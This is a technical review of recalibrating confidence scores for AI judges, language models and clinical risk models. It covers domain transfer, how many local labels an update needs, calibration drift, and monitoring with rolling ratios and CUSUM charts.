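Neither label-free correction improved on the plain Platt map. Importance weighting changed nothing, and EM made the average worse than no recalibration. Using sixteen local labels worked best, but it lowered the Brier score only to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Temperature scaling probably did little harm because the raw scores were so poor. A high temperature moves every confidence close to 50%, which greatly improves on the raw Brier score of 0.414 but provides almost no information.

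Local labels did better with better judges, while imported maps did worse. The four newer judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Imported Platt maps raised this to 0.317 and made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt maps fitted on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. An imported map raised it to 0.284, and 16 local labels lowered it to 0.180 without making any transfer worse. Some of the gain from local labels may come just from learning how often the small model's answers are right in each domain, which the intercept of a Platt map can capture.

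### Why the label-free corrections failed

Afrin and Shihab tested their importance weighting on artificial shifts created from the judges' real records. In a covariate shift designed to need weighting, the plain Platt map had a Brier score of 0.324. Estimated weights lowered it to 0.256, about the same as the 0.257 with the true weights, so the method worked when its assumptions held.

The real domains, such as programming tasks and questions about news articles, hardly overlapped. The researchers estimated the weights with a classifier based on the words and word pairs in each question, and in the median transfer it separated source from target perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. No source question resembled the target much more than any other, so the weights were almost equal after the researchers capped and rescaled them. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, and the weighted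 map was practically the same as the unweighted one.

This does not show that the chance of a correct answer changed for any given question. Describing the questions by difficulty instead of vocabulary might reveal some overlap. But the developer would then have to assume that a question of a given difficulty is equally likely to be answered correctly in either domain.

EM, as Saerens and colleagues describe it, needs good probabilities and enough new cases to estimate the base rate, but here the probabilities came from maps fitted on 24 answers, and the new cases were 16 scores. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the difference between real domains is not label shift. That is plausible, but the small samples could also explain some of the harm. In the artificial label shift, where EM's assumption was true, it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, about a third of the improvement that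 the true base rate gave.

### The accuracy gap as a warning

A developer cannot reliably predict when an imported map will fail by comparing accuracy in the two settings. The comparison requires some labels from the new setting, and a difference in accuracy is informative only if the map's average confidence stays the same. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while the average output stays at 80%, the calibration error must be at least 20 points, but if the average output also falls to 60%, calibration may be perfect. Equal accuracies do not show that the map is still calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in the swapped domain described earlier.

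In the main experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score from an imported Platt map was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second model's answers, it was 0.09. Sampling error alone would weaken the correlation, because an accuracy of 50% estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of about 12 points. Computing the gap from the same labels as the outcome would have raised the main experiment's correlation to 0.44, which could have made the gap look like a useful warning.

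The raw Brier score on the 16 target answers better predicted how well a transferred map would do, for both sets of answers. Afrin and Shihab also turned the accuracy gap into a formal test that rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed a set limit. With 1,024 labels from each setting, the test rejected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded that limit. They recommend using scarce labels to fit a new map instead.

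### Decisions at a fixed threshold

A better Brier score did not always lead to better decisions. In another test, the system accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 50%, and otherwise abstained with a penalty of 0.5. Platt maps fitted on all the other domains raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. They lowered many confidences to below 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

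The extra abstentions account for about 0.185 of the 0.221 increase. The remainder is odd, because it implies that the accepted answers contributed more to the total than before, even though there were half as many. The developer could still have avoided the extra abstentions. A Platt map with a positive slope keeps the ranking, so a lower threshold would have accepted the same answers as before. Anyone who replaces the map in a running system therefore has to check every threshold that depends on it.

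The study's size limits all these comparisons. Each transfer has only 24 test answers, so individual results are very noisy, and the 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. The 95% interval for the share of transfers made worse runs from 2% to 26% for imported temperatures and from 0% to 24% for temperatures fitted on 16 target labels, so the difference between 13% and 9% could easily be chance. For summarisation and one set of factual questions, the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, and a small language model labelled the borderline cases. A developer with thousands of benchmark labels could fit better source maps than these, but more source data would not remove the difference between the domains.

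### Settings that overlap more

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) used a different description of the questions and 500 labelled source answers, and also found almost no overlap between source and target when the task or subject changed. The study then divided GSM8K questions at random, guaranteeing overlap by giving each one a probability between 20% and 80% of going to the target. In this test, estimated weights worked as well as the true ones. Weighting may therefore help when a familiar kind of question becomes more common, but not when users bring an entirely new task.

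*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies importance weights to conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single probability and aims for the set to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, the developer takes the probability the model assigned to the correct option on each source question, subtracts it from one, and finds a cut-off that is at least as large as about 90% of the results. If the cut-off is 0.95, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 5%.

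The new version weights the source questions by how typical they are of the target, using numerical representations of their meaning. It also adds an artificial value of infinity, with a weight equal to the largest given to any source question, which raises the cut-off. If a few source questions carry most of the weight, the infinite value's weight can reach 10% of the total, and the set then contains every option. The sets therefore get larger when the source questions provide little relevant information.

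Lin, Li and colleagues tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With the standard method, every model had pairs for which the sets contained the correct answer well under 90% of the time. The weighted method raised the median coverage for every model, but its sets were somewhat larger. Coverage improved most where the standard method had done worst, and the researchers take this as evidence that the weighting responds to the shift. Larger sets alone would produce some of this pattern, because pairs with coverage near 100% have little room to improve.

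The method's guarantee is 90% minus a term that depends on how much the score distributions differ between source and target, and measuring that difference requires target labels. The method also cannot restore the ranking when confidence scores no longer rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found AUROCs of about 0.5 on very difficult biomedical questions, and argues that reweighting is insufficient in such cases.

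If the developer knows which groups of questions may become more common, separate thresholds for each group can replace weighting. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied models that answer only when they are confident enough to keep errors below 10%. When the mix of groups changed, a single threshold exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds removed the violations for two of the three models on a set of school science questions, but those models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. When the prompt changed, the researchers had to recalibrate to restore the guarantee.

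### Training on the model's own signals

Some recent methods train a language model to improve its confidence estimates while it is in use. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) take the training signal from the model itself and update the model only when the incoming questions change. This reduced the expected calibration error by 56% to 78% across four small models and four domains, without labels. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports better confidence estimates and accuracy on target tasks without labels.

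These results do not contradict the impossibility proof, because the methods assume that the model's own signals remain informative in the new setting. That assumption is reasonable when the model can detect a poor answer after writing it, but much less so when it lacks the relevant fact. In the earlier election example, the model would probably rate its outdated answer as correct, and training on that rating would make it more confident in the answer.

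## How many local labels an update needs and which update to choose

Labels from the new setting make most of these assumptions unnecessary, but someone has to check each answer or wait for each patient's outcome. Which update makes sense depends on the number of labels. A complex update will fit chance patterns in the sample if there are only a few dozen labels, but with several thousand it may correct errors that a simple update would leave.

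### The ladder of updates

Medical statisticians arrange the possible updates by how many numbers each one estimates from local data. The table adds the nearest equivalent for an AI system:

| Update | Numbers estimated | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | Keep the benchmark's map |
| New intercept | 1 | Shift the map up or down |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | Fit a new Platt map |
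| Re-estimated coefficients | One per predictor, plus an intercept | Retrain the probe |
| New predictors or a new model | More | Build a new confidence signal |

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, compared such updates on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was developed on 3,339 patients from one study. The researchers updated it on samples from a much larger study, ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 with 700 deaths, and tested the results on other patients. They preferred updates that estimated few parameters. They advised re-estimating coefficients only with a fairly large sample and with shrinkage, which pulls each new coefficient partway back towards its value after simple recalibration.

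*Updating methods improved the performance of a clinical prediction model* (2008) adds a step to the ladder before full re-estimation. After recalibrating, the analyst changes only the coefficients that still clearly differ in the new population.

The jump from the third row to the fourth is much larger for a probe than for a clinical score, because a risk score may have ten coefficients and a probe on a language model's activations can have thousands.

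### Letting the data choose

A hospital could test each update against the original model, but this tends to favour updates that are too elaborate. If the intercept is badly wrong, every update that includes a new intercept will fit significantly better. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, instead compare the fully re-estimated model with each simpler version in turn:

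1. Compare it with the original model. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Compare it with the original plus a new intercept. If it does not fit significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If it does not fit significantly better, use those two numbers. Otherwise, use the re-estimated model.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, and the value needed for significance rises with the number of extra parameters. For a model with p predictors, the three tests have p + 1, p and p − 1 degrees of freedom.

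One of their examples is a model that uses seven predictors to estimate whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to harm him. Among the 409 patients used to build it, 20% had indolent cancer. In a Rotterdam screening programme, 49% of 278 men did, and the model's predictions were far too low. The first test gave a statistic of 326, above the 15.5 needed for significance, so the model needed an update. The second gave 7.3, below the 14.1 needed, so the procedure stopped at a new intercept, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

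The new intercept was 2.58 higher, which raises a predicted 10% to 59%. The change in base rate alone implies a correction of only about 1.4, which would have raised 10% to 30%. A hospital that used the prior-odds formula would therefore have corrected about half the error on the logit scale.

Re-estimating all the coefficients would have made the model worse. One coefficient went from −0.05 to −1.74 and another changed sign. After a correction for overfitting, the re-estimated model had a calibration slope of 0.86, compared with 1.01 for the original. Re-estimating with only the first 100 men gave a slope of 0.76.

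The procedure can still select the wrong update when the sample is small or large. In a small sample, it may keep a model that needs correcting, because the first test covers all the coefficients at once. In the prostate example, an intercept error is significant only if the test statistic reaches 15.5, compared with 3.84 if the intercept is tested alone. In a large sample, trivial improvements become significant. With 822 patients, the procedure selected full re-estimation of a model of death after brain injury, although this fitted no better than a new intercept and slope once Vergouwe and colleagues had corrected for overfitting.

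An AI developer with a fixed confidence score could use a shorter version that ends at the Platt map. The first test would then have two degrees of freedom and need a statistic of only 6.0 to reject, so it would detect a wrong intercept with far fewer labels.

### What 50, 200 and 1,000 cases can show

The usual advice on sample size concerns validation, which measures a model's performance without changing it. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, suggested at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. Simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models* showed that even 200 patients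 with the event and 200 without are often too few to measure calibration precisely.

A small validation study can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, in which the predicted risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk still ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies. Most real validations of COVID-19 models were also small. According to Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, 79% of the published ones had fewer than 100 events.

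The easiest quantity to estimate is the base rate. For an accuracy of p measured on n randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n):

| True accuracy | 50 answers | 200 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±13.9 points | ±6.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 80% | ±11.1 points | ±5.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| 95% | ±6.0 points | ±3.0 points | ±1.4 points |

At 80% accuracy, the margins correspond to about 0.7, 0.35 and 0.15 on the logit scale. The intercepts of Llama-3.1-8B's maps for GSM8K and GSMHard differed by 2.2, so 50 labels would have been enough to correct most of an error that large, but not to tell whether accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%.

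Estimating the slope takes more data. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applies Riley's method to the same COVID-19 model and finds that a validation needs 1,056 patients, mainly to estimate the slope to within 0.15. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would be about 0.34 with 200 patients and 0.7 with 50. If the true slope were 1, a sample of 50 could easily give an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5.

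Riley and colleagues do not offer these calculations as guidance for updating, but the slope's uncertainty also applies to an update, because the same regression measures the slope in a validation and fits it for an update.

All these figures assume that cases are independent. Debray and colleagues point out that patients from one hospital tend to resemble each other. Similarly, 200 answers given to one customer may provide less information about the whole deployment than 200 spread over many customers.

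### Updates in Cape Town and Kenya

Masconi, Matsha and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of model updating strategies*, tried each of these updating methods on five scores for undiagnosed diabetes. They used data from 1,083 people in Cape Town, 162 of whom had the disease. They fitted the updates on about two thirds of the participants and tested the updated scores on the rest.

The predictions from all five scores were too extreme, with calibration slopes between 0.26 and 0.54. A new intercept, with or without a new slope, improved the calibration of every score. Changing a few individual coefficients improved calibration further for three scores, but re-estimating all the coefficients did not help.

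The reason may be that some of the re-estimated coefficients were implausible. In the Cambridge score, the coefficient for taking corticosteroids went from 2.19 to −0.66, and only five people in the fitting data took them. The coefficient for former smokers became −11.3, which would divide a person's odds of diabetes by about 80,000. Masconi and colleagues had used shrinkage, so shrinkage evidently does not prevent every absurd estimate.

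Adding new predictors gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination for the scores where the researchers tried it, but they did not think the improvement was large enough to recommend any of the updated scores. The test data contained only 44 people with diabetes, too few to rank the updates reliably.

*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* had far more data. One of the models it recalibrated was built in Malawi to predict death among children in hospital with pneumonia. In 20 Kenyan hospitals, the original model's predictions were much too low, with a calibration intercept of 0.81, but its slope was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1. The researchers fitted a new intercept and slope on 30,343 children, then tested the updated model on 20,326 children admitted later. The intercept fell to 0.13 and the slope was 1.08.

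According to the study, the updated model was still not perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration is too strict a standard to be useful, because with 1,948 deaths in the test data even a small error is statistically significant. An intercept of 0.13 means that a child with a predicted risk of 8.5% actually had a risk of about 9.6%. Before the update, the odds were off by more than a factor of two.

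Adding more children from the earlier years would probably not have removed the remaining error, because a larger sample reduces chance error but cannot show how later patients will differ. Mortality rose from 8.1% in the fitting data to 9.6% in the test data, and the share of children with severely low blood oxygen rose from 13% to 24%.

### Flexible maps with few cases

Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on a small sample. The model predicts whether people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease within four years. About 51% of the people used for training did, compared with 18% of those who joined the study later. Bondade fitted both maps on 205 of the later participants and tested them on the other 206:

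| Map | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 1.72 |
| Platt | 0.117 | 0.68 |
| Isotonic | 0.120 | 0.14 |

A slope of 0.14 means the isotonic predictions were far too extreme. Only about 37 of the 205 people in the fitting data can have developed the disease. Isotonic regression gives a risk of 0% to everyone who scores below the lowest of these cases, and it can give 100% at the top of the scale. The logits of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the analyst has to replace them with large finite numbers, and one unexpected case among the test patients can then distort the slope. The Brier score penalises such a case much less, which probably explains why the two maps' Brier scores are so close, although the difference would matter more to a patient who had been told their risk was zero.

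Platt scaling did better, but it also overcorrected. The original predictions were too moderate, with a slope of 1.72 (Bondade calls them overconfident, but that would mean a slope below 1). After Platt scaling, they were too extreme, with a slope of 0.68. The map must therefore have applied a slope of about 2.5 (1.72 divided by 0.68). So one half of the participants needed a slope of 2.5 and the other half 1.7, although both halves came from the same study. The 95% interval for the slope after Platt scaling, 0.45 to 1.00, just includes the ideal value of 1, but it is too wide to offer much reassurance.

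With 1,000 labels, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression can matter much less. In one test from *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, a small DeepSeek model rated the emotional intensity of texts and stated its confidence. Platt scaling lowered the calibration error from 0.464 to 0.020, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.019. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so even with the same 1,000 labels it left the error at 0.398.

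### Label budgets for language models

In *BAS* (2026), Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to answer SimpleQA questions and state its confidence. It was right about 12% of the time. The researchers then fitted isotonic maps, varying the number of labelled answers from 10 to 1,000, and tested each map on 1,000 other answers.

They also introduced a measure called the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). A user with threshold t accepts an answer if its confidence is at least t. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. The BAS is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s has a BAS of s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

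| Labels | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | −0.66 |
| 10 | 0.239 | −0.072 |
| 25 | 0.137 | −0.016 |
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.093 | −0.005 |
| 250 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.000 |

Fifty labels gave almost the full improvement. The error was higher with 100 labels than with 50, probably by chance. But a user who rejected every answer would also get a BAS of zero. Giving every answer a confidence of 12% would have scored 0.12 + 0.88 × ln(0.88), or about 0.008, slightly better than the isotonic map did with 1,000 labels.

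The map therefore seems to reflect little beyond how rarely the model was right, and 50 labels are enough to estimate that. The result does not show that 50 would be enough to learn the shape of a more informative score. The AI judges in Afrin and Shihab's study showed a similar limit. Using 16 local labels made their scores only slightly better than always answering 50%.

An accurate model presents the opposite problem, because a random sample of its answers contains few errors. DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the medical exam questions correctly in the same study, so a sample of 50 answers would contain about four errors on average. Collecting the 100 errors required by the old validation rule would take nearly 1,300 labels. A sample of 16 labels has a 27% chance of containing no errors, and fitting to such a sample would push every confidence towards 100%.

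The developer can find more errors by checking a larger share of the low-confidence answers. This does not bias a Platt map of the right shape, as long as the developer selects answers by confidence alone. But it leaves fewer labels for the high-confidence answers, whose errors are the most likely to mislead users.

Fitting the recalibration map to answers that users complained about would bias it, because users complain more often about wrong answers. If a wrong answer were ten times as likely as a correct one to enter the sample, the fitted odds of being right would be a tenth of their true value. The slope would still be correct if complaints depended only on whether the answer was right, and a separate random sample could then be used to reset the intercept.

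### Combining old and new labels

A developer with 50 local labels usually has thousands from the benchmark as well. One simple way to use both is to average the old and new estimates of each parameter, giving the new one a weight of

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is how much the parameter typically varies between settings and SE is the standard error of the local estimate.

Suppose 50 labels give a standard error of 0.35 for both the intercept and the slope, roughly as in the calculations above. If intercepts typically vary by 1 between settings, the local intercept gets a weight of 89%. If slopes vary by only 0.1, the local slope gets a weight of 8%. The developer would then use an intercept close to the local estimate and a slope close to the benchmark's. If slopes varied as much as they did for the diabetes scores, the local slope would get more weight.

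Pooling the original data with the new sample can also work. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, studied how to add a new test result to an existing risk model when only a small sample includes that result. Re-estimating many coefficients on the small sample led to overfitting. Combining that sample with the original data, and statistically estimating the missing test results, gave good models in every scenario they tried.

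*BUDDY*, a 2026 method for language models, combines a large source dataset with a small one from deployment. It first fits an ensemble of calibration maps on the source data, then applies a separate temperature to each group of questions. Finally, it refits the calibration with importance weights, so the examples most like the deployment data count most. It calibrated better than the alternatives on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

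Like other weighting methods, it needs some overlap between the two datasets. It also assumes that both involve the same task, so a developer whose users bring a new task would have to rely mainly on the local labels.

### Fitting the map for one decision

Many systems use confidence for a single decision, such as whether to treat a patient or show an answer. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that when a higher score always means a higher risk, a recalibrated score gives the greatest possible net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. Errors elsewhere don't reduce the net benefit as long as they leave each person on the correct side of the threshold.

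A 7.5% threshold for statins implies that the benefit of treating someone who would have had a cardiovascular event is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not (0.925 / 0.075). Ordinary Platt scaling does not use this ratio. It fits one line to all patients, so those with very high risks can pull the line away from the correct value at 7.5%.

Mishra and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first is a Platt map that gives each patient the weight

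w = exp(−(o − R)²/λ)

where R is the threshold, o is a smoothed estimate of the event rate among patients with similar scores, and λ controls how quickly the weight falls. With λ = 0.01, patients whose event rate is 7.5% have a weight of 1, those at 17.5% have a weight of 0.37, and those at 27.5% have a weight of 0.02. The second method considers only the intercepts and slopes that give the highest net benefit, and chooses the one among them that fits the data best. In part of the MESA cohort, both methods gave the Pooled Cohort Equations a higher estimated net benefit than standard recalibration did.

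The weights reduce the effective sample size, so 200 patients with an average weight of 0.3 count as about 60. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest checking first whether standard recalibration is good enough. The analyst tries every cut-off on the original score and finds the highest net benefit. If standard recalibration comes within one standard error of this maximum, the special methods may not be worth using.

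An AI developer can use the same check. Suppose a system should show an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, because a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. The developer then only needs to find the raw confidence at which 75% of answers are right, and labels near that point are the most useful. But if the product later shows the confidence to users, or the threshold changes to 90%, the developer needs labels from elsewhere on the scale.

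## Calibration drift over time and how it is monitored

Calibration drift is the worsening of a model's calibration while it stays in use. A recalibration map that fits a hospital's patients or a company's users today may not fit them in two years. Drift has the same causes as the errors that appear when a model moves to a new place. But it happens without anyone deciding to use the model somewhere new, so the error can grow for years before anyone looks for it.

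### How fast calibration drifts

In 2013, Hickey and colleagues showed that heart surgery outcomes had improved so quickly that EuroSCORE, a 1999 risk score, soon became outdated, according to Jenkins and colleagues. Hickey's group also let the score's coefficients vary over time and found that they changed. This suggests that surgery had not become safer by the same factor for every patient, so updating only the intercept would have corrected the average prediction but left some patients' predictions wrong.

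Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues of seven models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened. Both the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors had changed. The regression models increasingly overpredicted risk, while the error of the random forest and the neural network stayed small.

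Calibration seems to drift more often than ranking does. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 clinical studies that had tried to correct for changes over time. Calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination (ranking) had worsened in only 3 of 12. Those three studies all used data from the same Boston hospital, where a change of record-keeping system was part of the problem. Because the review included only studies that had tried a correction, it can't show how often models drift in general.

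Drift was unusually fast during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) covers 34,912 patients at 12 New York hospitals from March 2020 to May 2022. Its calculator predicted whether a patient would be alive 28 days later. Actual 28-day survival rose from 77% in the early data to 89% among the 25,677 patients who came later. The average gap between predicted and observed survival grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points, while the AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758.

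### Yearly, triggered and continuous updates

The simplest way to deal with drift is to update the model on a fixed schedule. The developers of QRISK, the British cardiovascular score, refit it every year. This limits how long an error can last. However, *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) points out that patients' predicted risks jump on the day of the update even though their actual risks do not.

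A newly refitted model can already be out of date. If a disease steadily becomes more common over five years of data collection, the predictions of a model fitted to all five years match the risk at the middle of the period. If the risk rises 4% a year, those predictions are about 9% too low by the last day. One remedy is to estimate the coefficients from all the data and the baseline risk from only the most recent data.

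The second option is to monitor calibration and update the model only after an alarm. Levy and colleagues checked the latest 2,000 patients, moved this window forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the average gap exceeded 3 percentage points. They tried several kinds of update on their calculator and on an ordinary logistic regression:

| Update | Average gap, calculator | Average gap, logistic regression |
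|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 11.6 points |
| New intercept after an alarm | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| New intercept and slope after an alarm | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Re-estimated coefficients after an alarm | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Bayesian update at every step | | 2.4 points |

A new intercept removed most of the error, as one would expect when survival has improved for nearly everyone. The researchers preferred to fit a slope as well for their calculator, but did not think re-estimating the coefficients was worth the extra data.

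The last row is an example of the third option, continuous updating. A Bayesian model treats its current coefficients as a starting estimate and adjusts them as new outcomes arrive. A forgetting factor gradually reduces the weight of older data. One study in the 2018 review used a factor of 0.99, which halves the weight of an observation after 69 updates. That could take a few days in a busy hospital if the model updates after every patient, but almost six years if it updates once a month.

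Jenkins and colleagues compare the costs and benefits of these schedules in their 2021 paper:

| Schedule | Example | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | EuroSCORE | Cheap and simple | Errors can last for years |
| Yearly | QRISK | Errors last less long, and developers can add predictors | Regular funding and labour, with drift between updates |
| After an alarm | The COVID-19 calculator | Updates only when needed | A steady supply of outcomes, and staff to act on alarms |
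| Continuous | Bayesian updating | Fastest reaction, with no need to store old data | Hard to validate and explain, and the same patient may get a different risk each day |

A continuously updated model is hard to validate because each version may be used for only one patient. Jenkins and colleagues therefore suggest validating the updating system as a whole, by recording every prediction before its outcome is known and scoring all the predictions together.

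More complex updating methods have not clearly worked better than simple ones so far. In the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, Bayesian updating corrected drift but did no better than fitting a new intercept or slope. Levy and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For most clinical scores, a simple update triggered by a drift alarm seems the better choice, provided the alarm is reliable.

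### Counting events in a moving window

The easiest monitor is a rolling observed-to-expected ratio:

1. Take the most recent cases with known outcomes, for example the last 500.
2. Divide the number of events among them by the sum of their predicted probabilities.
3. Repeat as new outcomes arrive, dropping the oldest cases.

Calibration drift in an accurate AI system is easier to notice if we count wrong answers rather than right ones. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to each of 500 answers, so we expect 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If accuracy falls to 75%, the ratio of observed to expected answers is 0.94 for right answers, which looks harmless, and 1.25 for wrong answers. Both ratios describe the same error and are equally unlikely to be due to chance. With perfect calibration, the ratio for wrong answers would stay between about 0.82 and 1.18 in 95% of such samples.

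A small window gives noisy ratios, but a large one is slow to show recent changes because it still includes many old cases. If a model's predictions suddenly became 12 percentage points too low, a window of 2,000 patients would show an average error of only about 3 points after the first 500 new patients.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so it is safer to compare observed and expected events within each risk group, as Ebrahim (2026) does in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*. Grouping can also reduce false alarms caused by data-entry errors, a few of which can set off some sensitive tests that examine each record separately. In simulations with a correct model and 1,000 records, one corrupted record raised the false-alarm rate of one such test from 5% to 12%. Ten raised it to 63%, compared with about 10% for Ebrahim's grouped test.

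### Why repeated looks mislead

A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst uses it once. Using it on ten separate samples raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 40%.

The chance of a false positive rises more slowly if each look adds a little new data to the old, but it still rises. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 such looks at an ordinary comparison of two groups and got a false-positive rate of 37.6%. Checking many groups of cases makes the problem worse. In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026), checking 40 patient profiles once gave an 18.9% chance of at least one error, and checking them at 20 points in time gave 76.2%. A company that checks ten question topics every day for a year would have a similar problem.

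An analyst who knows the number of tests in advance can use a stricter significance level for each. Ten tests at the 0.5% level, for example, have a total false-alarm rate of at most 5% (10 × 0.5%). But real drift must then become larger, or last longer, before a test detects it. The approach also fails if monitoring has no planned end, because repeated testing at any fixed level will eventually produce a false alarm.

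### The CUSUM chart

Factories have used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in production. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues adapted the chart to surgery by comparing each patient's outcome with the predicted risk. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to calibration in general.

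The analyst first chooses an error worth detecting, which Franck and colleagues express with the same two parameters as a Platt map. For example, the analyst may want to know if the odds of a correct answer have halved, which corresponds to a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.69. The chart then works as follows:

1. For each new outcome, calculate its probability if the model is still calibrated, and its probability if the chosen error is present.
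2. Take the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. Call this W.
3. Add W to the running total, but never let the total fall below zero: S_new = max(0, S_old + W).
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit.

Suppose the system gives an answer 80% confidence, but its odds of being right have halved from 4:1 to 2:1, so the true probability is 67%. A wrong answer then adds log(0.33/0.20) = 0.51 to the total, and a right answer subtracts 0.18. While the model is calibrated, the total changes by −0.04 per answer on average, so it stays near its floor of zero. Once accuracy falls to 67%, the total rises by 0.05 per answer on average. Without the floor, a long period of good calibration would push the total so far down that it would take a long time to rise again.

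Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulation. At each step, they generate thousands of possible outcomes as if the predictions were right, calculate the running total for each, and set the limit so that only a small share exceed it. With a share of 0.5%, we expect about one false alarm per 200 steps. In their tests with one prediction per step, false alarms came after 225 to 234 steps on average. The charts detected a doubling of the odds after 37 predictions on average, a halving after 38, and a slope of 0.5 after 28.

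These conditions are favourable, because each chart was designed to detect exactly the error that occurred and the predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For answers given with 95% confidence, halving the odds raises the total by only 0.017 per answer, so an alarm would take nearly three times as long as at 80%. A company that checked 200 answers a day would also get about one false alarm a day, so it would need a much stricter limit.

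The researchers tested the chart on an image classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals, using a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. They trained and recalibrated the classifier without any images of birds or planes. The chart raised no alarm during 3,500 images of familiar kinds. Birds and planes then made up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm after 33 images from the new mixture. A slower change would take longer to detect. Of four charts designed to detect different errors, two missed the change, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect should run several.

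A fast alarm also leaves little data for an update. Only outcomes from after the change reflect the new situation, and 33 outcomes are far too few to fit a reliable slope. Franck and colleagues advise against recalibrating automatically in any case, because the cause of the drift may need a different remedy. In their example, the classifier needs training on birds and planes.

### Tests that allow unlimited looks

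A CUSUM chart controls how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually produce one. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever producing a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts and however often someone checks the results. They can be understood as bets against the model's calibration, as in Valentin (2026), *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*.

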